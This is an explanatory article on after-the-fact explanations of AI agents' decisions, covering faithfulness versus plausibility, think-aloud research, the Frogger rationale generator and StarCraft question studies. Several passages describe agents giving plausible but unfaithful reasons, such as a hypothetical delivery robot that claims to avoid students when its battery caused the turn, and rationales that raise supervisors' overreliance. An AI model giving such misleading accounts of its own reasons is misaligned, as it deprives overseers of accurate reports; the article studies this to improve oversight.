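# Explaining an AI agent's decisions after the fact: think-aloud studies, rationales, and their effects on understanding and trust

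## What an after-the-fact explanation is and how its quality is measured

A post-hoc explanation of an AI agent's decision is an account, produced after the decision, of why the agent acted as it did. It comes from something other than the process that made the decision, which may be a second program, a language model commenting on its own output, or a person watching a replay. Most modern agents run on neural networks, which are large sets of learned numbers that even their developers can't understand just by reading them, but the people who supervise, repair or work beside these agents want to know why they act as they do. Researchers in computer science and psychology mainly study explanations either by asking people to say or write why they think an agent acted, or by giving people the agent's own explanation and testing its effect on them. Both kinds of research face the difficulty that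 an explanation can make people feel better informed without making them better able to do anything.

### A robot that turns back

In this field, an agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions in an environment, each affecting what comes next. Its policy, written π, is the rule for picking an action in each situation, or "state". The action it picks in state *s* is π(*s*). Many agents learn their policy through reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward that their designers have defined, and over many attempts shift towards the actions that bring the most total reward.

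The designers of a hypothetical delivery robot on a university campus reward it for delivering parcels and penalise it heavily if its battery runs out on the way. Halfway across a footbridge where two students are standing, the robot turns round and goes back to its depot. A program that describes the robot's behaviour in everyday language gives the explanation "I turned back because people were in the way and I didn't want to hurt anyone." In fact, the robot's policy responded to the battery, which had dropped below 40 per cent, and the robot would have turned back even if the bridge had been empty.

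That sentence is a rationale, a post-hoc explanation in everyday language that gives the reasons a person might have had for the action. It is plausible, meaning that a reader would find it convincing, but not faithful, because it does not match what caused the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg set out these terms in 2020, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. "The battery was low" is more faithful than the remark about the students, and naming the 40 per cent threshold is more faithful still. A printout of every calculation in the robot's network would be more faithful than either, but nobody could use it.

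The quality of an explanation is separate from the quality of the decision it explains. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully how it reached its answer. Such an explanation is useful because it shows the reader where the mistake lies. A convincing explanation that has little to do with the cause of the decision is a problem. This can also happen with reasoning text, the step-by-step text a language model writes before its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that this text can describe a valid way to reach the solution that differs from the one the model's computation followed.

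Since nobody can observe a large network's reasons directly, researchers assess faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a proxy based on prediction, in which people or programs given a faithful explanation should predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs better than those without it. For example, if the same two students are on the bridge tomorrow and the robot's battery is full, someone who believed its rationale will wrongly expect it to turn back, while someone who knows about the battery will correctly expect it to cross.

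A prediction test is a proxy for faithfulness, and it can score a false explanation well or a faithful one badly. Suppose students gather on the bridge only around five o'clock, when the robot's battery has usually run down. The false explanation then predicts the robot's behavior very well until somebody fits a bigger battery. The test therefore needs cases in which the rival explanations predict different behavior. A faithful explanation that readers cannot follow will not help them predict anything, so the result depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

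### Thinking aloud

Much of the research on how people explain agents uses think-aloud studies, a method from psychology in which participants describe their thinking on a task aloud. Researchers record and transcribe what they say, then sort the statements into categories, which is called coding. In a concurrent session, participants talk while doing the task. In a retrospective session, they talk afterwards, often while watching a video replay. In a paired session, two people work together and researchers record their conversation, which feels less odd than talking to oneself but lets each partner's ideas influence the other's. Coding by hand is slow. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both transcription and coding for 640 people who played the Game of 24, a mathematical reasoning task, and found moderate agreement between the automatic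 codes and those of human coders.

*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) bases its theory of verbal reports on short-term memory, which holds whatever a person is attending to at the moment. People can report only what passes through it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head can mention the intermediate product 315, because they had to hold on to it. Someone adding 3 and 4 has no intermediate step to mention, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. With heavy practice, the steps of more complicated skills also become automatic, and people can no longer report them.

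From this, Ericsson and Simon derived three levels of talk. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they first have to put a thought, such as a mental image, into words. At Level 3, they have to filter, infer or generate information that they would not otherwise have attended to. Requests for reasons fall under Level 3. *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking* (Choi and Arguello, 2026) gives "Why did you do that?" as the typical prompt. Voicing one's thoughts and explaining them are therefore different activities, although both produce a recording of someone talking about a task.

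### Can people report their own reasons?

The theory was in part a defence against the argument Nisbett and Wilson had made three years earlier in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was of the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. When interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

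In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs and then did a word-association task. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when the experimenter asked for a detergent. Eight such pairs doubled the average rate of target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

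Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who have to name a cause judge which causes would be plausible rather than search their memory for the actual one. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Participants read a long job application with five details that the experimenters varied, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her and then reported how each detail had influenced their ratings. Observers who never saw the application guessed the influences from a one-line description of each detail. For how much participants liked the applicant, their reports correlated 0.89 with the observers' guesses and −0.31 with the actual effects. For her intelligence, where common sense was right, the reports correlated 0.94 with the actual effects and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98, so even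 the accurate reports didn't show that participants knew more about their own judgments than the observers did.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the position effect to avoid looking foolish, and that the factor the experimenters manipulated may not have been the most important cause of a given answer.

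Ericsson and Simon replied that the errors came from the questions. Participants could answer many of them without recalling what they had thought, and others were about things that had never been in memory, such as why a person had behaved differently from people in another experimental group. They also argued that in most of the studies too much time had passed, which is hard to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's statement that they and others had usually asked immediately, often within seconds. The points about the questions are stronger, but they narrow the dispute more than they settle it. Ericsson and Simon themselves wrote that for many activities people's motives and reasons may not be available "directly or even at all". Both sides expect answers to "why" questions to involve a good deal of inference.

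More recent work has found introspection to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch, each option varying on nine attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in one of films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and who earned a bonus for accuracy, did clearly worse, so in these studies people knew something that an outsider could not work out. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and about half of those in the home studies relied on a single attribute (the correlations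 stayed high without them).

The older result may matter more for the study of AI agents. A person explaining why an agent turned back is always in the position of Nisbett and Bellows's observers, because they have no memory of the decision to consult. They offer a theory of what would plausibly produce such behaviour, usually modelled on a human being.

### Does talking change the task?

Talking during a task could change a person's thinking, even if their report of it is accurate. Fox, Ericsson and Best tested this in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (2011) by pooling 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who worked silently. The effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts and actions raised performance.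 Every kind of talk tended to slow people down. Ericsson was testing his own theory, but later evidence mostly agrees. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) found that thinking aloud did not disrupt performance on a test of reflective thinking.

*Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes one exception, an experiment in which older adults who thought aloud gained the equivalent of 11 IQ points on a test of abstract reasoning, though nobody has established why. People's impressions of thinking aloud vary too. When Choi and Arguello asked 44 people how it had affected half an hour of online research, eight said it had divided their attention and five said it had helped them focus.

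If explaining makes people better at a task, repeatedly asking participants why an agent acted as it did may teach them about the agent while researchers measure what they know. Participants who only watch, or who only voice their thoughts, might understand the agent less well. This is only a suspicion, because nobody in the pooled studies was explaining an AI agent, but a careful study would include a group that does no explaining.

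### What the method contributes to research on agents

Researchers put think-aloud talk to three different uses, and its validity means something different in each.

Researchers can record people thinking aloud about their reasons as they play a game, then train a system to attach similar reasons to an agent's moves, as in work on the arcade game Frogger. Even if the players were honest, their words describe human play, and nothing in the procedure ties those words to the agent's policy. The resulting rationales can therefore be very plausible, but there is no particular reason to expect them to be faithful.

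The think-aloud method can also show how observers understand an agent. People watch the agent act and say what they think it is doing. The method is best justified for this use because the research is about the observers' own thinking, so even a mistaken remark about the agent is evidence of how the observer understands it.

Finally, researchers can ask people to think aloud as they use an explanation, to learn which parts they read, which they skip and where they go wrong. A test score alone would not show that a participant reached the right answer by ignoring the explanation.

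### The yardsticks

The simplest way to judge an explanation is to ask people to rate how much they agree with statements such as "I understand how the robot decides" or "I trust the robot". Trust here means a person's stated confidence in the agent. Ratings are easy to collect, and they record people's opinions. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should also measure what people can do.

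A mental model is a person's working idea of how the agent decides, and a mental-model score measures how accurate that idea is. Participants write their model down or pick it from a list, and researchers mark it against what they know about the agent. This requires an answer key, which is easy to write for a robot with a known battery threshold. For a large network, the researchers may have to rely on their own theory of how it decides.

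Prediction tests need no such key, because the agent's behaviour supplies the right answers. Gyevnar and Towers describe several kinds:

- *Next action.* Given a state *s* and an explanation, the participant predicts π(*s*). Will the robot cross or turn back?
- *Goal.* Researchers train several versions of the agent on different rewards, and the participant works out which goal a particular version is pursuing.
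- *Counterfactual.* The participant identifies a change to the situation, from *s* to *s′*, that would make the agent act differently, so that π(*s′*) ≠ π(*s*). Removing the students would be a wrong answer, and charging the battery a right one.

Error-finding tests measure whether people can spot a bad decision or locate the fault behind it. This is a different skill from prediction, since someone may predict perfectly that the robot turns back below 40 per cent and never notice that 40 per cent was more than enough for the trip. A fair test also counts false alarms, because a participant who flags every decision will catch every error.

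The last measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the agent's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is the measure closest to a supervisor's job, and the one for which trust ratings can most easily be misleading.

### Why higher trust is not by itself a good result

Suppose a supervisor reviews 100 of the robot's decisions to turn back and can let each one stand or overrule it. The robot is right in 70 cases and wrong in 30. The supervisor first reviews the decisions without explanations, then reviews a comparable set with fluent rationales that always sound sensible. In the invented numbers below, the first count is without explanations and the second is with them.

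| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent right** (70 cases) | Appropriate reliance: 56, then 66 | Under-reliance: 14, then 4 |
| **Agent wrong** (30 cases) | Overreliance: 9, then 27 | Appropriate rejection: 21, then 3 |

With explanations, the supervisor accepts 93 decisions instead of 65, and a questionnaire would very likely show that trust rises too. But the supervisor handles fewer cases correctly (accepting the right decisions and rejecting the wrong ones), 69 instead of 77, when approving everything unread would have scored 70. The share of good decisions accepted rises from 80 to 94 per cent, while the share of bad ones accepted rises from 30 to 90 per cent. The rationales have made nearly every decision look acceptable, so the supervisor can hardly tell good decisions from bad ones. A more faithful explanation might lower trust but improve supervision by exposing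 the robot's over-cautious battery rule.

The danger extends beyond invented robots. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two 2026 studies, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

The share of wrong decisions in an experiment also affects whether it can detect overreliance. If the robot were right 95 times in 100, a supervisor who approved everything would handle 95 cases correctly, and a rationale that encouraged this would look like a success. Researchers therefore have to include enough wrong decisions and report acceptance separately for right and wrong ones.

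## A Frogger agent that gives reasons learned from players thinking aloud

Frogger is a 1980s arcade game in which the player steers a frog across lanes of traffic and then across a river by jumping between floating logs. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues, most of them at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained one program to play the game and another to give a reason for each move in everyday English. The second program learned from people who talked about their moves as they played. Ehsan and Riedl (2020), in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, say they chose Frogger because people can learn it quickly and apply their own intuitions to it, whereas reinforcement learning is not intuitive to non-experts.

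Their agent learned by tabular Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. It stores a number Q(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates the total reward to expect after taking that action there. After training, it takes whichever action has the highest number:

π(*s*) = the action *a* for which Q(*s*, *a*) is largest

An exact answer to "Why did the frog jump left?" is therefore that left had the highest number, which doesn't help most people understand the move. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, proposed offering the explanation a human player would have given for the same move.

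### The 2017 version

Twelve players on three continents recorded themselves playing Frogger and thinking aloud, transcribed the videos with an online service and matched their own remarks to individual moves. This produced 225 pairs of a move and a reason. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that takes the board before a move, the move and the board afterwards, and produces a sentence like those the players had spoken. They then trained a neural network on the grammar's sentences.

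Free-form explanations are hard to score automatically, because two good explanations of the same move may hardly share a word. Synthetic sentences made scoring possible because each comes from a known rule. The researchers matched the network's output to the most similar sentence the grammar could produce and checked whether that sentence came from the right rule. On three maps with different densities of obstacles, the rule was right in 69 to 80 per cent of test cases, whereas always choosing a map's most common rule would have been right in 17 to 20 per cent. This test is a fair measure of whether a sentence suits the board, but not of whether it explains the agent's choice, because the rules describe what players tend to say in a given position.

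The researchers also asked 53 people to imagine that they were trapped under a dome they needed to survive, while robots fetched their food across a field of boulders. Three robots made identical moves, but one gave rationales, one announced its moves ("I will move right") and one displayed numbers. Participants found the rationales most satisfying and the numbers least satisfying. One participant wrote that the robot that gave rationales "felt like a friend rather than a robot", although another complained that it talked too much.

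Ehsan and colleagues suggested a follow-up that would add more and more errors to the rationales to see how inaccurate they could become before people lost confidence. This experiment would have been informative, but their next Frogger studies didn't include it.

### Sixty players explain their moves

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, dropped the grammar and trained on what players had said. Their version of Frogger paused after every move so the player could explain it aloud. The pause lasted 10 seconds, but players could take more or less time. Speech-recognition software turned each explanation into text that the player could correct. A trial with 14 people had shown that players often repeat a move for the same reason, so a "redo" button let them reuse their last explanation. After the game, they could step through a replay and edit any of their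 explanations. Sixty people spent about 36 minutes each on the task and produced over 2,000 samples, which the researchers used for training without cleaning them.

The pause ties each remark to one move on one board, which the network needs. It also meant that players gave a reason for a move they had just made instead of voicing thoughts as they arose. This is Level 3 talk in Ericsson and Simon's scheme, though the researchers describe the procedure as a think-aloud protocol. The researchers asked for a reason even when a player had moved out of habit. The delay was short, but the corpus is still better evidence of how people justify moves in Frogger than of how they choose them.

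### From a board to a sentence

The researchers treated generating rationales as a translation problem. They wrote the board out as a sequence of symbols, one for each object on the grid, and added the frog's position, its latest action and the number of lives left. This sequence, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, serves as the sentence to be translated. An encoder network processes the symbols in order and condenses them into a set of numbers. A decoder network then produces the rationale, *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, one word at a time, using an attention mechanism to weight each part of the input. In training, the two networks learned to produce the sentences that players had spoken after making those moves on those boards.

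They trained two versions of this system. The focused view received only the 7×7 window of squares around the frog, which was also all that the agent needed to play well. The complete view received the whole board, with a 20 per cent chance that any square would hold a dummy value, so that the network would not latch on to coincidences. The researchers expected the first to produce short, local reasons and the second to produce longer ones about strategy. These are their rationales for two of the moves:

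| Move | Focused view | Complete view |
|---|---|---|
| Right | There were cars to the left and in front, "so I needed to move to the right to avoid them" | "I moved right to be more centered", which leaves more time to react to a car from either side |
| Left | "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log" | The logs are "not going to reach me in time", and the frog will jump off "if the law goes to the right of the screen" |

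("Law" is presumably "log", misheard by the speech-recognition software and then learned by the network.)

The two generators give different reasons for the same move to the right, and those reasons would lead a reader to expect different behaviour. On an empty road, a reader who believed the first reason would see no need for the frog to move right, while one who believed the second would still expect it to drift towards the centre.

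Neither version takes as input the Q-values, which determine the agent's choice. The rationale *r* is a function of the board and the move alone, *r* = *g*(*s*, *a*), so the policy π affects it only by supplying the move. If two agents with different policies both jump left from the same position, the generator produces the same rationale for both. Even if one of them jumped because of a flaw in its training, its rationale will still sound like something a sensible player would say. The delivery robot that turned back on the footbridge had the same problem.

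### How people rated the rationales

In the first of two studies, 128 people watched five short videos, each showing one move with three rationales for it. One rationale came from the network, in its focused-view version for half of the participants and its complete-view version for the rest. Another was a human explanation that three researchers had unanimously picked from the corpus as the best for that move. The third was a human explanation drawn from the corpus at random. On a five-point scale, participants said how far they agreed that each rationale

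- made them confident in the character's ability to do its task,
- looked as if a human had made it,
- adequately justified the action, and
- helped them understand why the agent behaved as it did.

Both versions of the network beat the random explanations on all four measures, and the best human explanations beat both versions. The complete view scored higher than the focused view. It also came closer to the human explanations, partly because participants rated those lower when they appeared next to complete-view rationales. The researchers think participants were probably rating the three explanations against one another.

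In the second study, 65 new participants compared the two versions. They chose the complete view by 48 to 15 as the one that made them more confident in the agent. They also preferred it by 46 to 17 for a companion robot that had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected but not wrong. Without knowing how the versions differed, participants described the difference much as the designers had intended. One wrote that the complete view takes into account "the entire picture".

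From the written comments in the first study, the researchers identified five qualities by which people had judged the rationales:

- *Contextual accuracy*: it correctly describes the relevant events on the board.
- *Intelligibility*: it is coherent and mostly free of errors.
- *Awareness*: it reflects an adequate understanding of the rules of the environment.
- *Relatability*: it justifies the move in a way the reader can identify with.
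- *Strategic detail*: it shows foresight and planning.

Participants did not always interpret these qualities the same way. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign that a human had written the text, while others thought only a human could have written text without mistakes. The list leaves out whether the rationale gives the agent's actual reason, which I think is more important for the study of explanations.

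Participants could use the video to check a remark about a truck, but not one about why the frog had moved.

### What the ratings establish

A random explanation is something a player said about a different move on a different board, so it may well mention a truck that isn't there. Beating this baseline shows that the network's sentences fit the scene. The researchers call the baseline low and say that beating it establishes only that the rationales are not nonsensical. A harder comparison would have used fluent sentences that fitted the scene but gave the wrong reason.

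The moves in the videos also came from human players, not a learned policy, so the studies could not have shown whether participants understood such a policy. The researchers fed these moves into the generator, and participants rated the results as explanations of an agent. They did not have to predict the frog's next move or find a mistake. One participant preferred the complete view because knowing the agent's plans "would allow me to catch mistakes earlier before it makes them". An error-finding test could have checked this claim about performance.

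Ehsan and Riedl write that the focused view accurately reflects what the agent is considering, and that they expected the complete view to use information the algorithm ignores. Yet people had more confidence, by about three to one, in the complete view, which has the weaker connection to the agent. They often praised its long-term planning, but a tabular Q-learning agent does not plan when it moves. It looks up a few numbers, and any foresight comes from the training that produced them.

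Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that a rationale may not show how the agent actually made its decision, but they maintain that it still offers some insight into it. That claim needs evidence, which ratings of confidence and understandability can't provide.

### The case for rationales

Much of this criticism doesn't affect the researchers' main argument, because they never claimed that rationales show how the agent actually makes decisions. They argue that people communicate well by giving plausible motives for their actions, even when they have no conscious access to the real ones. Rationales are also quick to produce and need no technical knowledge, which matters to someone working alongside a robot in real time. The researchers would add other kinds of explanation where people need a deeper or more technical account.

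In MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Riedl recalls watching the Go program AlphaGo play the champion Lee Sedol while commentators discussed what the program was seeing and thinking. "That wasn't how AlphaGo worked," Riedl says, but the commentary felt essential to understanding what was happening.

The Go example supports a narrower claim, that commentary of this kind helps people follow the game even when it is wrong about the player. Rationales may likewise teach people about a task. *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020) reports that chess players who received automatically generated rationales improved more than players who practised for the same number of games without them, and that showing people only the best move did not have the same effect. However, those rationales drew on the chess program's internal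 representation of the task, and the Frogger generator received no such representation.

The comparison with human reasons is less convincing. If a person gives a doubtful reason, we can question them and see whether they act on it next time. The researchers acknowledge that users of the Frogger system could not contest a rationale or ask for another. The system also does nothing to make the agent's next move consistent with its last rationale.

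Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, object that rationales learned from non-experts' remarks could not distinguish robot failures that look alike. For example, a robot may stop in front of a table because the object it needs is hidden or out of reach. The researchers kept the translator design but trained it on sentences stating the true cause of each failure, which they knew because they had set up the failures in simulation.

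The first study tested handwritten explanations. Seventy non-experts watched a simulated robot fail at moving objects around a kitchen, then identified the cause and suggested a remedy. Participants improved more at identifying causes when the explanation included the circumstances ("because the object is hidden from view") than when it named only the failed action or when they had no explanation. In a second study, with 41 people and a simulated office, the network's explanations helped people identify causes about as well as the handwritten ones.

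Identifying the cause was fairly easy, since the explanation more or less stated the answer. Choosing a remedy was harder, and the network's advantage over no explanation on that task fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Even so, the experiment measured what participants could do, and it suggests that the Frogger system's main limitation was the content of its training sentences rather than the translator.

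### Readers with and without a background in AI

The Frogger rationales were meant for people who know little about AI. In *The Who in XAI* (XAI means explainable AI), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021) compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers with no knowledge of programming or AI. They used the space-rescue story from 2017 and again showed three robots making identical moves. One gave rationales, one announced its actions and one displayed its Q-values as a column of unlabelled numbers. Participants ranked the robots on understandability, confidence, intelligence, friendliness and whether they deserved a second chance after failing.

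Across both groups and all five rankings, the odds of a higher rank were 5.5 times as high for the rationale robot as for the action-announcing robot, which did better than the numerical one. The AI students preferred rationales to announcements on every question, but the people without an AI background clearly preferred them only on friendliness. Rationales are supposed to serve people without an AI background, though with 83 people the study could have missed a modest preference in that group.

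Some of these participants valued the plain announcements because they confirmed that the robot was doing what it said. The rationale robot was also charming, with lines such as "I'm not just winning at life, I'm biwinning!", so its high ranking doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

Both groups trusted the numbers to a surprising degree. The students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults, although few worked out what the numbers meant. One student wrote that the robot seemed to know what it was doing, but admitted that they "did not know what it was going to do in the future". A participant without an AI background wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent."

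Ehsan and colleagues call this faith unwarranted, and it was for the many readers who were impressed by the numbers without understanding them. But the Q-values were the only one of the three displays that determined what the robot did, and they were useful to a few students, who realised that it always took the action with the highest number. Knowing this is enough to predict a move if the numbers appear beforehand, but as the researchers point out, it doesn't explain why that number was the highest.

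The two groups came from different places, and the researchers could not assign people to them at random, so factors other than AI training may explain part of the difference. The rankings also measure people's impressions, as in the earlier studies.

### From trained translators to language models

Collecting thousands of spoken reasons for every new environment is laborious, and large language models have largely removed the need for it. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues gave a ready-made language model a few examples and a set of rules approximating the agent's policy, and the model wrote the explanation without any training on human rationales. Riedl's group has also moved towards explanations more closely connected to the agent. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) bases them on how different sources of reward influenced the agent.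 Its user studies also test whether people who read the explanations can better predict what the agent will do, which the Frogger work did not test.

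## StarCraft players thinking aloud about a supposed AI

The Frogger system gave a reason for every move, whether or not viewers wanted one. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (Penney, Dodge and colleagues, 2017) examined what people want to know about an agent. The researchers showed experienced players a recorded game, told them that an AI was playing one side, and counted the questions they asked each other. Nearly three-quarters of the questions were about what was happening, and only about a tenth were about why.

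### Ten pairs and one replay

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies to fight over a map. Both play at the same time, often taking several hundred actions a minute. Each sees only the areas near their own units, so they send out scouts.

Penney and colleagues recruited 20 students who had played StarCraft for at least ten hours. They excluded computer science students because they wanted people who knew the game but not AI. The students worked in pairs on a 16-minute replay of a match between two human professionals. The researchers labelled the players "Human" and "CPU1" and told the students that CPU1 was an AI that still had some flaws. They deceived the students because they could not find a real agent that played well enough.

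The pairs could pause, rewind, move around the map and open panels showing what each player was building. They talked while trying to make sense of the AI's decisions, and filled in a form whenever they saw a "key decision point", an event critical to the game's outcome. Afterwards, the researchers played back a recording of the session and asked the pairs why they had chosen those points and why they had paused or clicked where they did. In Ericsson and Simon's terms, the questions that partners asked each other are better evidence than these interviews, in which people were asked to explain their own behaviour.

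### What the players asked

The researchers sorted the questions with a scheme that Lim and Dey developed in 2009 to study what people want to know about automated systems. They added one category for judgements of how good an action was. They had already used the scheme on professional commentary in *How the Experts Do It* (Dodge, Penney and colleagues, 2017), where two researchers working separately agreed on about 80 per cent of the codes. The researchers did not repeat this agreement check on the players' questions. The table gives the counts from both studies.

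| Type | Example from the players | Players' questions | Commentators' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What (anything a player did, or the state of the game) | "So he just killed a scout right?" | 148 | 595 |
| What could happen | "What's he gonna do in response?" | 16 | 376 |
| Why did | "What was the point of that?" | 14 | 27 |
| How to (rules and general strategy) | "You have to build a cybernetics core, right?" | 9 | 233 |
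| How good was that | "is it worth it to waste four units the second time?" | 8 | 112 |
| Why didn't | "Why aren't they attacking the base?" | 7 | 6 |

The players asked 202 questions, of which 148 were "what" questions and 21 were "why did" or "why didn't" questions. This surprised the researchers, because Lim and Dey had found that people most often asked for "why" explanations. About half of the why-questions came when players saw something unexpected or didn't see something they had expected. When play looked normal, they made remarks such as "This is a standard build" and moved on.

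In *The Shoutcasters, the Game Enthusiasts, and the AI* (2021), a longer account of the same research, Penney and colleagues divided the "what" questions further. The largest group, 43 per cent, were about what an object or action was. Others were about how many units there were, or when something had happened. Some came close to asking for reasons. The researchers counted "What's going on over there?" as a "what", although they took such questions to be about the purpose of what the players were seeing. They also counted "interesting that it's not even using those" as a "what", although it is nearly a "why didn't". In the original study, they mention 12 questions of the first sort and nine of the second. Moving all 21 into the "why" categories would raise those categories' share to about a fifth, so most of the questions would still be about the state of the game.

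### Commentators as a model for explanation

Professional StarCraft commentators, known as shoutcasters, explain a game to viewers who cannot ask them questions, so they have to guess what the audience wants to know. Dodge and colleagues studied them as a possible model for software that explains agents. The researchers used one game from each of ten professional matches, with 16 commentators in total, and coded 1,024 explanations by type, some under more than one. The commentators said why a player had done something in only about 3 per cent of the explanations.

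Dodge and colleagues suggest that well-informed viewers may not need reasons, or that reasons may take too long to give and absorb during a live game. A reason usually connects an earlier event to a later one, and the game continues during the explanation. Commentators often gave a general rule that implied the reason. One said that with four enemy units across the map "you need to produce more zerglings", which means fewer workers. The researchers coded this as "how to", but a viewer could also infer from it why the player was making so few workers.

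In *Wait, But Why?*, Robertson, Kokkinakis and colleagues (2021) tested these possibilities with 111 players of Dota 2, another fast strategy game. Everyone watched the same ten minutes of a professional match with its commentary. The first group saw nothing else, the second could open short notes on what had happened, and the third could open notes on why. On a seven-question quiz, the groups averaged 3.8, 5.0 and 4.6 correct answers. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant. The third group reported more mental effort than the first.

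Robertson and colleagues' experiment does not establish their conclusion that reasons are too demanding to take in during live play. The why-notes were more than three times as long as the what-notes, so the extra effort may have come from the reading. The quiz also covered only what had happened, such as who landed the first attack, so it could not show whether the third group had understood the reasons better. Robertson and colleagues also report Lim and Dey's earlier finding that why-explanations helped people predict a system's output better than what-explanations did, so people may seldom ask for the explanations that would help them most.

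Commentary is therefore a reasonable guide to what a system should show people while an agent is acting. It is less useful for working out what a supervisor needs, because commentators also have to entertain and their viewers do not have to decide whether to overrule a player.

### What it cost to keep up

The StarCraft pairs had trouble finding out what had happened, which may be why they asked about it so often. They spent between 21 and 61 minutes on the 16-minute replay. The fastest pairs let much of the game go by, while the slowest rewound repeatedly. One member of the slowest pair complained that too much was happening at once to follow.

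The participants' information also went out of date. Of the clicks they explained in the interviews, 21 per cent were to check whether something they had already looked at had changed, and another 46 per cent were for general monitoring, such as watching how a fight was going. Even a simple question could take several steps. One pair clicked through seven places on the map to find out whether the human player was building anything new, which they could have learned from a menu in two clicks.

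The pairs still left some key events unmarked. Eight of the ten pairs marked the building of new bases as key decisions, since a new base brings in more resources. The game's log shows eight such events, and only one pair marked them all. In nine of the cases where a pair missed one, the researchers could identify what had distracted the pair, and in eight of those it was fighting or the prospect of it. Some pairs missed a base begun 90 seconds into the game, when the map held only 13 objects. Pairs also stopped marking scouting at about the time fighting began, although scouting continued throughout. A missing form does not prove that a pair missed the event, since they may have seen it and not bothered to write it down. But some participants said they had missed things, and the professional commentators once overlooked the destruction of a whole base because they were watching a battle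 elsewhere.

People have to know that an agent built a base before they can ask why. This suggests a modest reading of the study, in which people first need to know what the agent did and then get to its reasons if they have time.

### Two pairs asked most of the questions

Pairs 3 and 10 asked 140 of the 202 questions, while two other pairs asked one each. Excluding pairs 3 and 10 barely changes the main result, because 45 of the remaining 62 questions, again 73 per cent, were "what" questions. "What" questions made up at least half of every pair's total.

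There is much less evidence on why-questions. The same two pairs asked 16 of the 21, and five pairs asked none. The finding that surprise leads people to ask why rests on about ten remarks, though Lim and Dey found the same pattern in a larger group, which makes it easier to believe.

The number of questions participants asked aloud is also a poor measure of their curiosity. Pair 4 asked one question in 32 minutes but marked 21 decisions about building, more than any other pair. Penney and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have kept quiet when they did not expect their partner to know the answer. This would affect why-questions most. Participants might have learned from their partner or the replay which unit had just died, but neither source could tell them why CPU1 acted as it did. People might well ask more why-questions of a system that could answer them.

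Another paper, *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), offers some support for the importance of facts. It reports that the most common type of question in a collection of people's questions for robots was about the details of what had happened during a task. Many people also asked why.

### The agent was a person

The deception worked. One participant said that CPU1 "must have been programmed to spam". The same participant noticed it spreading a kind of terrain that speeds up its units, and thought that "because he is an AI he does it well". CPU1 was a human professional, but the participant explained his habits by saying he was a computer. Like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, the participant gave a plausible-sounding cause, which in this case the researchers had supplied.

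The more serious problem with the counts is that professionals mostly play in ways that experienced players recognise. If people ask why when they are surprised, a human professional will prompt fewer such questions than an agent that plays strangely. The study is therefore good evidence that people watching competent, conventional play ask mainly about the state of the game, but it may badly underestimate how often people would ask for reasons when watching a real AI.

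By the time of the longer account, researchers had a suitable agent to study, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which had beaten the professionals TLO and MaNa five games to nil each. Penney and colleagues examined recordings of two commentators and of MaNa trying to make sense of its play. They concentrated on its odd behaviour and did not count question types, so there are no figures to compare with the earlier ones, but the experts clearly wanted reasons for what AlphaStar did.

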